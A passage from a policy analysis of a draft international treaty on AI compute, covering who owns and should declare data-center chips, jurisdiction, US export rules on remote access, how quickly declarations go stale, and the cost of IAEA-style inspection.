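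The June list of 42 working sites shows the same concentration. The five hyperscalers owned the chips at 30 of them, and Google alone at 14. Five other companies owned the chips at eight more: SpaceXAI, Alibaba, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale. The last three are neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. For the remaining four sites, Epoch AI knew who ran the building but not who owned the chips. A treaty limited to sites of this size might need reports from only ten or fifteen chip owners.

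Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than ownership of data centers generally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 57% of hyperscale capacity, but hyperscale sites make up only about half of all data-center capacity, so the three companies have little more than a quarter of the total. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* lists Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple and ByteDance as the next-largest hyperscale owners.

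Smaller owners are harder to count. The 29% of AI compute outside the five hyperscalers came to about 5.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dividing that total by a threshold gives the maximum number of other companies that could have reached it: 59 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, 590 at 10,000, 5,900 at 1,000 and about 370,000 at 16. As with sites, the real numbers must be much lower, because SpaceXAI alone had over half a million H100-equivalents by then.

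Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups most of the smaller neoclouds, businesses and institutions into a single "Other" category. Most of the declarants added by a lower threshold would come from this group. Google might have dozens of sites and one compliance department, but a firm with 50 servers usually has a single site and has to learn the rules for it. Lowering the threshold would therefore add almost as many companies as sites, and national authorities would have to find and supervise each company.

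A treaty that required AI developers to report, instead of chip owners, would produce a much shorter list and miss most of the compute. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Much of it is used to recommend videos and choose advertisements, or to serve the cloud companies' other customers. Those chips could be used to train a large model, so a treaty body would want to know where they were.

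Nearly all of these owners are private businesses. The five American hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, all owned by investors, had about 74% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments, public laboratories and universities must have had well under a quarter, since the remainder also includes the neoclouds and the Chinese companies. Epoch AI's category for China covers firms based there, and doesn't imply that the state owns their chips.

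Ownership in nuclear power is more mixed, and a government that owns its reactors already has much of the information it must declare. To declare AI compute, nearly every government would depend on records that private companies keep for their own purposes. Public institutions would make up a larger share of declarants if the threshold were very low, because a university with one or two AI servers would count as one site, the same as Colossus 2.

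## Who would declare a data center whose building, chips and workloads have different owners?

Several companies may each hold part of the records a government would need to declare a single data center. One company may own the building and another the chips, while a third runs the chips as a cloud service and a fourth rents them to train a model. A treaty has to specify which company reports what, because otherwise the same chips could appear in the register several times or not at all.

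### The layers of a data center

The bottom layer of a data center is the land and the electricity supply, which usually comes from the local utility. The next layer is the building, followed by the chips and their network. A cloud service is the software and staff that make those chips available to rent. The workload is the job the customer runs, such as training a model.

*Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares a leased data center to an unfurnished apartment. It cites a forecast by the real-estate firm JLL that construction would cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026. This figure excludes the computers, because tenants usually supply them. The landlord of a 100-megawatt building could therefore spend about $1.1 billion without buying any chips. JLL expects the data centers built from 2026 to 2030 to add about $1.2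 trillion in property value, and thinks tenants could spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on equipment.

Companies combine the layers in several ways:

- **Owner-operated:** one company owns the building and the chips and runs its own work on them.
- **Leased building:** a landlord lets a whole building to one tenant, which installs its own chips.
- **Colocation:** a landlord divides a building among several tenants, each with its own chips. SpaceXAI's chips in a shared building in Atlanta are an example.
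- **Neocloud contract:** a neocloud installs and runs the chips, in its own building or a rented one, and sells the computing to a customer.
- **Separate financing company:** investors set up a company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to the firm that runs them. The legal owner of the chips may have no technical staff at all.

A neocloud can also rent space in a colocation building, fill it with chips that belong to a financing company and sell the computing to an AI developer. The building, chips and workloads then each have a different owner.

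### Meta's contract with Nebius

In March Nebius (2026), a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced a five-year agreement to supply Meta with $12 billion of dedicated computing capacity. The capacity will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips "across multiple locations", with delivery starting in early 2027. Nebius runs the chips and provides the cloud service for Meta's workloads.

Who owns the building can vary among a single cloud company's sites. According to Nebius, its data center at Mäntsälä in Finland was the only one it owned that operated throughout 2025. The rest of its capacity that year was in other companies' buildings or in sites that had not yet been open for a full year. In May 2026, Nebius began building its own campus on about 400 acres in Independence, Missouri (Nebius, 2026). A contract with Nebius could therefore involve a separate landlord at some sites but not others.

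Meta will buy up to $15 billion of further capacity under the second part of the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes this as capacity that Nebius is building for other customers. Nebius intends to sell it to them, according to Capacity's *Nebius inks $27bn AI cloud infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026), and Meta has committed to buy what remains available. If Meta declared everything it had agreed to buy and the other customers declared what they rented, some chips would be declared twice. Nebius could not state in advance who would be using them.

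The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* reports that Nvidia had announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days earlier. Owning shares in the cloud company would not make Nvidia an owner of its chips, so Nvidia would have nothing to declare as a shareholder. But a treaty that placed duties on "owners" would have to specify that it meant the owners of the hardware.

### Which company knows what

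The table shows what each company would normally know if the building, the chips, the cloud service and the workload all belonged to different companies. A company's contracts may give it more information, especially if it is a customer as large as Meta.

| Fact | Building operator | Chip owner | Cloud provider | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes | Yes, as stated in the lease | Yes | Often only the region |
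| Chip count | Rough guess from power use | Yes, from invoices | Yes | Only the chips it rents |
| Serial numbers | No | Yes, from invoices | Yes | Rarely |
| Network layout | Only cables into and between rooms | No | Yes | In part |
| Tenant | Only the company that rents the space | Only the company that leases the chips | Its direct customers | Itself and its own customers |
| Use | No | No | In part, from usage records | Yes |

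No column is complete, though the cloud provider's comes closest. The provider can't be sure what its customers are doing, and a direct customer may be reselling the computing. The building operator's guess at the amount of computing from power use could be far off, since slower chips like those at Zhangbei can need several times as much power for the same computing.

A landlord's building might hold 10,000 H100s that a financing company owns and leases to a neocloud, which rents 8,000 of them to an AI developer. If a treaty required every company to declare "its" compute, the landlord, the financing company and the neocloud might each report 10,000 chips and the developer 8,000, so the register would show 38,000. If the treaty required only "the operator" to report, the landlord and the neocloud could each reasonably take that to mean the other, and the register might show no chips.

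Serial numbers would solve the problem of double counting, because a clerk could see that four reports listed the same chips, but they would not reveal chips that nobody reported.

Colocation can leave chips undeclared even when every company is honest. Suppose three firms each keep 12 H100s in the same building. Together they have 36, which exceeds the limit of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but each firm is under the limit and may not know what the others have. The landlord knows who the firms are but not how many chips they own. Someone would have to be responsible for adding up the total, and the landlord could do it only if the tenants had to report their chip counts to it.

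These difficulties matter less at the largest sites, where a hyperscaler usually owns the chips and often runs them too. Split ownership is probably more common at smaller sites, where neoclouds and colocation tenants account for a larger share, so a lower threshold for declaration would bring in more sites where it is unclear who should declare.

### One licensee for a nuclear site

Nuclear facilities can also involve several owners. At the South Texas Project, several companies own shares of the reactors, and one company runs the plant for them. An enrichment plant mostly processes uranium owned by its customers, the utilities that will use it as fuel.

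Split ownership rarely complicates a nuclear declaration, because the accounting follows where the material is, regardless of who owns it. An enrichment plant adds a customer's uranium to its own books when the uranium arrives and removes it when it leaves. The licensed operator answers to the national authority for everything on the site, including material it doesn't own. It also has the staff, measuring equipment and access to find out what it must report.

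A chip register could borrow this rule by requiring the company in control of the chips to declare them, regardless of who paid for them. Control is less clear-cut in a data center. In a colocation building, the landlord controls the front door, the tenant holds the key to its own cage, and an engineer in another country may be able to reconfigure the machines remotely. The drafters would have to choose which kind of control counts. The most useful choice would be to make the declarant the company that installs the chips, connects them and can assign them to a job, because it already needs accurate records to do its work.

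### The host state or the company's home state

Once the companies have reported, a government has to file the declaration. If a Dutch company runs chips in Missouri for an American customer, both the United States and the Netherlands have a claim to file it, because international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often these two claims point to different governments. They asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and used ordinary web searches and industry databases where the result was unclear. They checked every entry by hand and ended with 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They left out the United States and stopped collecting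 data in the third quarter of 2024.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Close to zero |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operated 56% by value of the projects that reportedly involved AI. Richardson and colleagues weighted the projects by investment because few publish a chip count.

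The 48% is a rough figure. American companies' share would be 84% if they ran all of the unidentified projects, and 75% if they ran the same proportion of those as of the identified ones. The search question also seems to have favored government-backed projects. The sample contains similar numbers of private, public and mixed-ownership projects, whereas investor-owned companies hold most of the world's AI chips. Richardson and colleagues warn that projects in China are underrepresented and some entries cover several sites.

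The 48% also doesn't distinguish between companies that run data centers and companies that provide cloud services. The researchers counted either as the operator, so Equinix, which mainly rents out space, counted by default, just as Amazon's cloud business did. This matters for who should declare, because an American landlord and an American cloud provider give Washington very different information.

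Richardson and colleagues also calculated that the United States might have a legal claim over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They took 54% as the share on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centers, which make up only about half of all capacity. The total is therefore stronger evidence that jurisdictions overlap substantially than of exactly how much they overlap.

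The host state should file the main declaration, as the draft treaty provides, because only it can let an inspector into the building, cut off the power or revoke the permits. It also has a better chance than a home state of noticing a data center whose operator nobody has identified. A home state can often get records that the host can't, and the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In practice, the nuclear system also lists facilities under the host state. Westinghouse is American, but its fuel plant in Sweden is on the IAEA's list under Sweden.

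The home state could file a second list of the chips its companies run abroad, and the treaty body could compare it with the host state's declaration without counting the same chips twice. If Norway declared 20,000 chips at a site that the American company CoreWeave uses and the United States listed 25,000, someone would have to explain the difference. The second list would matter most where the host had not joined the treaty, because it would be the only declaration, but it would not give inspectors the right to enter the site.

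### The American rule on remote use

The United States has recently had to decide what data centers must know about their customers. For years its export controls covered shipments of advanced chips but mostly did not cover their remote use. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

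BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. It covers data centers that supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to one of these data centers. If a data center takes on customers like these after the chips have arrived, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027.

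Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network.

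To comply, a data center company has to know more about its customers than many landlords or cloud providers have needed to until now. It must check whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. It must also add up the computing those customers receive across linked sites and consider indirect access, such as through a reseller. This information would fill much of the "tenant" row in a declaration.

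Tracing ownership is difficult even inside the United States. Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to two California companies with Chinese parents. One had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent.

The rule would still be a poor basis for a register. A data center without customers from the listed countries needs no license under the remote-access provision, however many chips it has. The provision covers only overseas data centers, so it leaves out the American sites that hold much of the world's AI compute. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, for a total of 7,000, without reaching the threshold at any of them. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users, although the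 same chips could train a large model. To confirm that exemption, an official would need to know what the chips were doing, which data center companies know less about than anything else in their facilities.

The rule also doesn't specify which company has to act when a data center's customers change, since it names the owner, the operator and any other party to the transfer. This helps enforcement, because officials can pursue whichever company they can reach. But if a register took the same approach, each company could assume that another had filed.

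Another part of the rule comes closer to a declaration. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Washington, as the home state, will thus receive regular information about American companies' chips in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government will receive none through this rule, and there is no host-state declaration to compare with the companies' reports.

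An earlier American rule, from January 2026, required a list of tenants in one narrow case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a company that wants to export Nvidia's H200 chips must list the intended remote users in China and several other countries and describe how the buyer checks its customers. Governments can evidently demand such information when they control the sale, although a list of intended users soon needs updating.

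### Which company should have the duty to report?

The building operator would be the easiest company to find, since a data center needs permits and a large electricity supply and can't move. Its report would give every address and the name of every direct tenant, but not the chip counts and serial numbers that are the core of the register in the draft treaty.

The chip owner has those numbers on its invoices. But if the owner is a financing company, it knows only where the lease requires the chips to be, and may have to ask the lessee whether they are still there. It would know nothing about the network either, so it couldn't tell whether 1,000 chips formed one cluster or fifty. If the owner was a company registered in a third country just to hold the chips, the host state might struggle to make it respond at all.

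A duty on cloud providers to make declarations would cover address, chips and network together. Richardson and colleagues build on an earlier proposal that cloud providers keep records for governments and check AI developers' claims about their compute use. Taken literally, though, "cloud provider" excludes any organization that uses its chips only for itself, so Meta's own data centers would be exempt, as would a bank or a university with its own servers.

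Only tenants know what their work is for, and they may also be the only ones who know that a job runs in several places. A tenant could rent eight H100s from each of three providers and connect them over the internet to work on one task. Under the draft treaty, these 24 chips would be a single cluster that had to be declared, yet each provider would see only eight of them. But if tenants had the main duty to declare, chips that nobody was renting would go unreported, and many more companies would have to file, including a large share of the cloud industry's customers.

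The company that runs the chips is the best candidate for the main duty to declare, whether it sells computing to others or uses it all itself. Nebius would declare the capacity it supplies to Meta, and Meta would declare the chips it runs in its own buildings. To fill the gaps, building operators could list their occupants and the power each one uses, tenants could report large training runs, and chip owners could produce invoices on request. In a colocation building, the national authority would add up the tenants' chips so that competitors wouldn't have to reveal their numbers to one another or to the landlord.

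This requires more paperwork than a nuclear licensee's single set of books, but it gives the authority records from companies with different interests. If a neocloud with 10,000 chips reported only 6,000, its landlord's power figures and its lender's invoices could reveal the discrepancy. At a site where Google owns the building, designs the chips and runs its own models on them, Google would fill in every row of the table, and the authority would have far fewer outside records to compare.

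## How quickly would a declaration of AI compute go out of date?

A declaration describes what a state holds on one day and becomes less accurate from then on. How fast it goes out of date depends on how quickly the holdings change and how soon the state has to report each change. For nuclear material and sites, states have between about a month and more than a year to report.

### Deadlines for nuclear material and for chips

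INFCIRC/153 gives a state until 30 days after the end of the month in which its nuclear material changes to report the change. If a fuel plant receives uranium on March 1, the IAEA may not hear of it until April 30. For a new plant, the IAEA asks for preliminary design information as soon as the government decides to build it or authorizes someone else to, usually years before any uranium arrives.

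The Additional Protocol works more slowly. According to the US Department of Energy (2021), the first declaration is due within 180 days, and exports of listed equipment must be declared within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Most other updates are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year. A building built on a nuclear site in early January 2025 might therefore not be declared until May 2026, more than 16 months later.

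For chips, the only detailed deadlines are those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Event | Nuclear agreements | Draft treaty on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement enters into force | First report on material 30 days after the end of that month; first Additional Protocol declaration within 180 days | First register within 120 days |
| Stock at a site changes | Report within 30 days after the end of the month | Updated register at least every 90 days |
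| Shipment within the country | Report afterwards, as a change in stock | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Shipment abroad | Notice, normally two weeks before packing, above one effective kilogram | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| New site planned | Design information once the government decides to build | Nothing until chips are due to arrive |
| Buildings on a site change | Update by May 15 of the following year | No separate duty |

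Nuclear reporting deadlines are short for material, which moves all the time, and long for buildings, which rarely change. In the draft treaty, the regular update on chips can come later than a state's report on a uranium delivery. The advance notice of transfers is supposed to make up for this delay. It is also much stricter than its nuclear counterpart, because chips can't move until the technical body approves, whereas INFCIRC/153 doesn't let the IAEA hold up a shipment.

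The 120-day deadline for the first register is tight because each state must also move its covered clusters into declared facilities in that time. As an alternative, Scher and colleagues suggest doing this in stages, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, followed by those of more than 10,000 in the next 30. The first stage would probably cover about 30 sites and the second a couple of hundred. They point out that this would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

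### How fast AI compute is growing

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Since 2024, the chips sold in each quarter have had about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier. In 2023 the increase was roughly sixfold.

This figure describes additions, whereas a declaration lists the whole stock, which can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. The three rates are close, as expected when additions have grown steadily for some time.

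Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of those 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether chips take two quarters or one to go from sale to use. If most of the 36 million estimated for this December are installed, the operating stock has grown 2.3- to 3-fold in eleven months, again in the same range.

Because of the lag, a register of data centers would also miss chips that haven't been installed yet. Between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents were in warehouses, on trucks or waiting for installation. The draft's definition of a covered cluster doesn't require the chips to be plugged in, so under a literal reading, a distributor's warehouse with 17 boxed H100s would count as one and have to be declared. The lag may be getting shorter, at least at some companies. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of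 that year it said installation took a matter of weeks.

### The share of capacity that a declaration misses

Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every D months and nobody removes any chips. A declaration that is t months old then misses this share of the capacity the country has today:

share missed = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

A country that declares 1 million H100-equivalents on January 1 and doubles its capacity every nine months has 1.26 million on April 1. The declaration leaves out 260,000 of these, or 21%. By the next January 1 the country has 2.52 million, and the year-old declaration leaves out 60% of them.

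| What is growing | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Missed after 3 months | Missed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 24% | 67% |
| AI compute capacity, Li's estimate | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | 21% | 62% |
| New AI capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 21% | 60% |
| Nuclear material under safeguards, 2010–2018 | 2.7% | 26 years | 0.7% | 2.6% |

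A nuclear declaration thus misses less growth in a year than an AI declaration would in two weeks. The nuclear row shows only net growth, and far more fuel than that moves around in individual batches. But an IAEA official using last year's total would still be nearly right about how much material a country has, whereas last year's chip total would cover less than half of the current chips.

States update their Additional Protocol declarations each May, and just before each update the latest declaration is more than 16 months out of date. A declaration of AI compute on the same schedule would by then omit about 72% of capacity. The draft treaty's 90-day register would omit about a fifth just before each renewal and 11% on an average day. A fifth of the present world total is about 7 million H100-equivalents, or five times the capacity of Colossus 2.

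The gap between the register and the actual number of chips would exist even if every state were honest. An inspector who finds more chips than the register lists therefore can't tell from the register alone whether the extra chips are new or someone left them out on purpose.

The transfer notices in the draft would close most of this gap. Officials could take the last register, add the chips that have since arrived and subtract those that have left, much as the IAEA keeps a running book stock between physical stocktakings. The 90-day register would then be a regular check on the running total. So the percentages in the table apply to a treaty that relies on periodic declarations alone, or to one whose transfer notices don't work.

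Growth at this rate may not last. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and argues that compute cannot keep growing so fast unless the economy changes fundamentally. In June, it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, quarterly updates would be fairly accurate, with a declaration missing 8% of existing compute after three months, but yearly updates would still be poor, with 29% missing after a year.

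### New generations and old chips

Chip makers release a new generation roughly every two years. Epoch AI estimates that sales of Nvidia's H100 began at about 6,000 chips in the third quarter of 2022 and reached almost 800,000 a quarter two years later, including the closely related H200. Nvidia began selling the H100's successor, the B200, in the last quarter of 2024. It has since started shipping the next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had booked no Rubin sales by the end of the quarter that closed in July 2026.

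Chipmakers also release upgrades between generations. By January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A register that gave only the number of chips would become misleading even if the number was right, because one B300 has as much computing power as eight A100s, the chips that came before the H100.

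So far, new chips have mostly added to the stock of old ones rather than replaced them. Epoch AI can leave retired chips in its totals because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock. How long AI chips last is disputed, but the answer makes little difference at present. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than L years old make up 2.5^(−L) of all the compute ever sold. That is 6% for three years, 3% for four and 0.4% for six. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, a register that never removed any would overstate capacity by only about 7%.

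The declaration would be further off on the number of chips, because old chips are slow and many of them make up that 6%. An inspector checking a list of serial numbers would notice this more than one adding up H100-equivalents. Owners currently have good reason to keep old hardware running, though. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If growth stopped, replacement of old chips would become the main source of change. Cloud companies commonly depreciate servers over four to six years. If they also replaced them on that schedule, a country with a constant number of chips would replace 17% to 25% of them every year. A year-old register would still give the correct total, but up to a quarter of its serial numbers would be out of date. This is probably the slowest that AI compute could change under normal commercial conditions, and it is still much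 faster than reactors open, close or change owners.

Some of the old chips would go to new owners. Epoch AI's sales data exclude resales, so a treaty body would need the transfer notices to track used chips from one site to another.

### Changes of chips and changes of name

Colossus 1, the first of SpaceXAI's two large data centers in Memphis, has grown, changed ownership and gained a tenant in two years. The company says it built the data center inside a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, according to BOND, an investment firm. Epoch AI dates its first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2, 2024, and its second 100,000 to February 17, 2025, less than six months later. By May 2026 it had about 300,000. By then its owner, xAI, had become part of SpaceX, and Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole site.

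| Event at Colossus 1 | What would change in the draft treaty's register |
|---|---|
| First 100,000 H100-equivalents | A new entry with location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections |
| Growth to 200,000, then 300,000 | Quantities, serial numbers and connections |
| xAI becomes part of SpaceX | Nothing |
| Anthropic rents the site | Nothing |

Because the register leaves out owners and tenants, only growth in the number of chips would have made it out of date, which saves a lot of updating. In October 2025, for example, a group of investors that included BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, a company with about 50 campuses, for about $40 billion. A sale like this doesn't move any chips, just as transferring a reactor license doesn't move the reactor.

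A change in the named owner can still matter to a treaty body. If a Norwegian company sold its data centers to an American one, the United States would have to add them to any list of chips its companies ran abroad. Changes of tenant matter more, because the tenant decides what the chips do. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the register would have shown no change.

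How often tenants change depends on the customer. OpenAI rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. Meta's agreement with Nebius runs for five years. Cloud companies also rent out chips by the hour, so a server's tenant can change several times a day. A declaration could sensibly name the tenants with long contracts for large numbers of chips, but a list of the rest would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

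### Do buildings and power connections change more slowly?

One could object that all this concerns the contents of data centers, while the buildings and the substations that supply them stay where they are. A treaty body that knew every building and how much electricity it could draw would have a fair idea of where the chips were, even if its register were out of date.

The addresses in a declaration would go out of date slowly. Large data centers can't move, so their entries would rarely become false. An old list would be wrong mainly because it left out new sites, and the biggest of these take time to build. Epoch AI found that sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, though the shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. A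 government that overlooked a building site until the roof was on would still have about five months' warning, which is longer than the interval between registers in the draft treaty.

Power capacity grows nearly as fast as compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity. At those rates, a year-old record would be 56% below the current one for power and 70% below it for compute. The data centers OpenAI rents had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, so a declaration of power from the end of 2024 would have missed 68% of the new total. A declaration of computing capacity would have missed about 76%. Compute grows faster than power because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

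The warning time is also much shorter when a company moves into an existing building. At Colossus 1 it was four months, including the time taken to turn a factory into a data center with 100,000 chips. Installing a few hundred chips in a colocation building with spare power would require no construction. Construction time therefore gives the most warning for the few dozen largest sites, which are the easiest to find anyway, and almost none for the small sites that a low threshold would include.

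The draft treaty would be more useful if it required states to declare large data centers, with their planned power capacity, when construction starts. Article V covers chips and the places that hold them, so a state doesn't have to declare an empty data center. The IAEA, by contrast, lists reactors before they produce power, as it did at Barakah. With earlier declarations, inspectors would often know about a new site a year or more before the first chip arrived. These declarations would need few updates, and the treaty body would know where to expect the next transfers.

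### Repairs and sales under a 14-day rule

The draft treaty's 14-day rule for transfers does the most to keep its register up to date, but it would also interfere most with ordinary business. It applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international", with no minimum quantity. The technical body must approve each transfer, and inspectors must have the opportunity to watch it.

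For new data centers, two weeks is a short time. A company that orders thousands of chips knows the delivery date well in advance and could file its notice while the chips were still at the factory. The number of notices would be a bigger problem. The stock of AI compute grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, enough to fill some 670,000 servers with eight B300s each, or 1,800 servers a day. Handling a notice for every server would take up all of the technical body's time. If each notice covered a hundred servers, it would receive about 18 a day, though many shipments would need a second notice for the trip from a distributor to the data center.

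Repairs are harder to plan. Suppose that 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 fail each year. That is about 14 a day, and each failure could involve two transfers, one to bring in a new chip and one to return the old one to the manufacturer. A large operator could keep about 190 spares, or 0.2% of its chips, to cover two weeks of failures. Fitting a spare that was already on the register would arguably not be a transfer. A university with three servers might not have a spare, and would then have to run without the chip, or possibly without the whole server, until a replacement was approved. The draft makes an exception for emergencies, but only for reasons of safety or security.

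Under the draft, the broken chip would also continue to count as a working chip until the technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. INFCIRC/153 has a similar rule for nuclear material (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *IAEA Safeguards*, 2026). Safeguards end only when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, diluted until it is no longer usable, or become practically impossible to recover. The strictness makes sense in both cases. Without it, a state could, for example, divert a few thousand working chips by reporting them as broken. But the site in the example would accumulate 5,000 broken chips a year while it waited for certificates.

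Sales of used chips could be delayed while the technical body decides whether to approve them. Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft creates a presumption that it will approve sales and transfers between members, but the draft sets no deadline for the decision, so a buyer who needed chips within a week would have to rent them. Sales should be easier when the chips stay where they are. The 14-day rule refers to routing, custody and receipt, which suggests that it concerns physical movement. If so, a bankrupt neocloud could sell its servers to another company in the same building without waiting two weeks, although Article VI would still require the technical body to authorize and track the sale.

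The nuclear system avoids most of these delays by letting operators move material within a country before the state reports it. A treaty on compute could do the same for repairs. An operator could immediately replace a broken chip with a declared spare of the same type and report both serial numbers within a few days. The 14-day rule would still apply to chips moved between sites. Inspectors would lose the chance to watch each replacement, but they could ask to see the broken chip, which the operator would have to keep until someone certified its destruction. They would also have reason to visit a site that reported many more failures than others with the same hardware.

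## What would declaring and inspecting AI compute cost?

The IAEA's spending on inspecting nuclear material is the best available guide to what an inspectorate for AI compute would cost. In 2023 the IAEA spent about €190 million on verification. Of this, €161.8 million came from its regular budget, which is funded by compulsory contributions from member states, and €28.4 million came from voluntary contributions by governments and other donors. According to the IAEA's summary of the year, it had 848 safeguards staff and carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days.

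The American Nuclear Society lists the same quantities for an earlier year. That year must be 2018, since World Nuclear News gives the same number of verifications for it. The IAEA spent €157.5 million that year.

| Cost per | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility or location on the IAEA's list | €120,000 | €139,000 |
| Verification in the field | €52,000 | €61,000 |
| Day in the field | €12,000 | €13,000 |

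Total spending rose by 21% in five years, about as much as consumer prices in the euro area, so the real cost of the system barely changed.

A day in the field costs €13,000 because most of the work is done away from nuclear sites. The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who would each spend about 52 days a year at the sites if they did all the fieldwork themselves. The €13,000 also pays for preparing visits, reviewing camera recordings, checking states' reports, studying satellite images and analyzing samples in laboratories.

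Later figures are similar. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 3,155 verifications over 14,777 days. In 2025 it carried out just under 3,000, according to Xinhua, and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026. If voluntary contributions stay at their 2023 level, the total will be about €200 million, or €144,000 for each of the 1,388 facilities and locations on the 2024 list.

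Costs vary widely around these averages, since a hospital with a few grams of uranium needs much less attention than an enrichment plant. If the small holdings had cost nothing, the 724 facilities would have cost €263,000 each in 2023.

The averages also leave out general management. In 2023, the IAEA spent €89 million on policy, management and administration across all its programs. Verification accounted for half of the spending on those programs, and adding half of the management cost would raise the €139,000 figure to about €172,000. A new treaty body would need its own lawyers, accountants and offices unless an existing organization took it in.

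### The same price for AI sites

The table multiplies the IAEA's 2023 average of €139,000 by the number of AI sites that might exceed each threshold. The site numbers come from the same rough formula as the earlier estimates.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Estimated sites | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | €4 million |
| 10,000 | 250 | €35 million |
| 1,800 | 1,300 | €180 million |
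| 1,000 | 2,000 | €280 million |
| 170 | 11,600 | €1.6 billion |
| 16 | 100,000 | €14 billion |

If Epoch AI has missed half of the largest sites, there are 60 in total, and the cost in the first row becomes €8 million. An inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could cover every site with more than roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, and the cost at that threshold would be more than seventy times what the IAEA spends on verification.

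Staffing would become a problem before funding did. At the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to sites, 60 sites would need about 12 inspectors, 1,300 would need 260 and 11,600 would need 2,300. The IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors takes six months, and 11 people completed the latest one.

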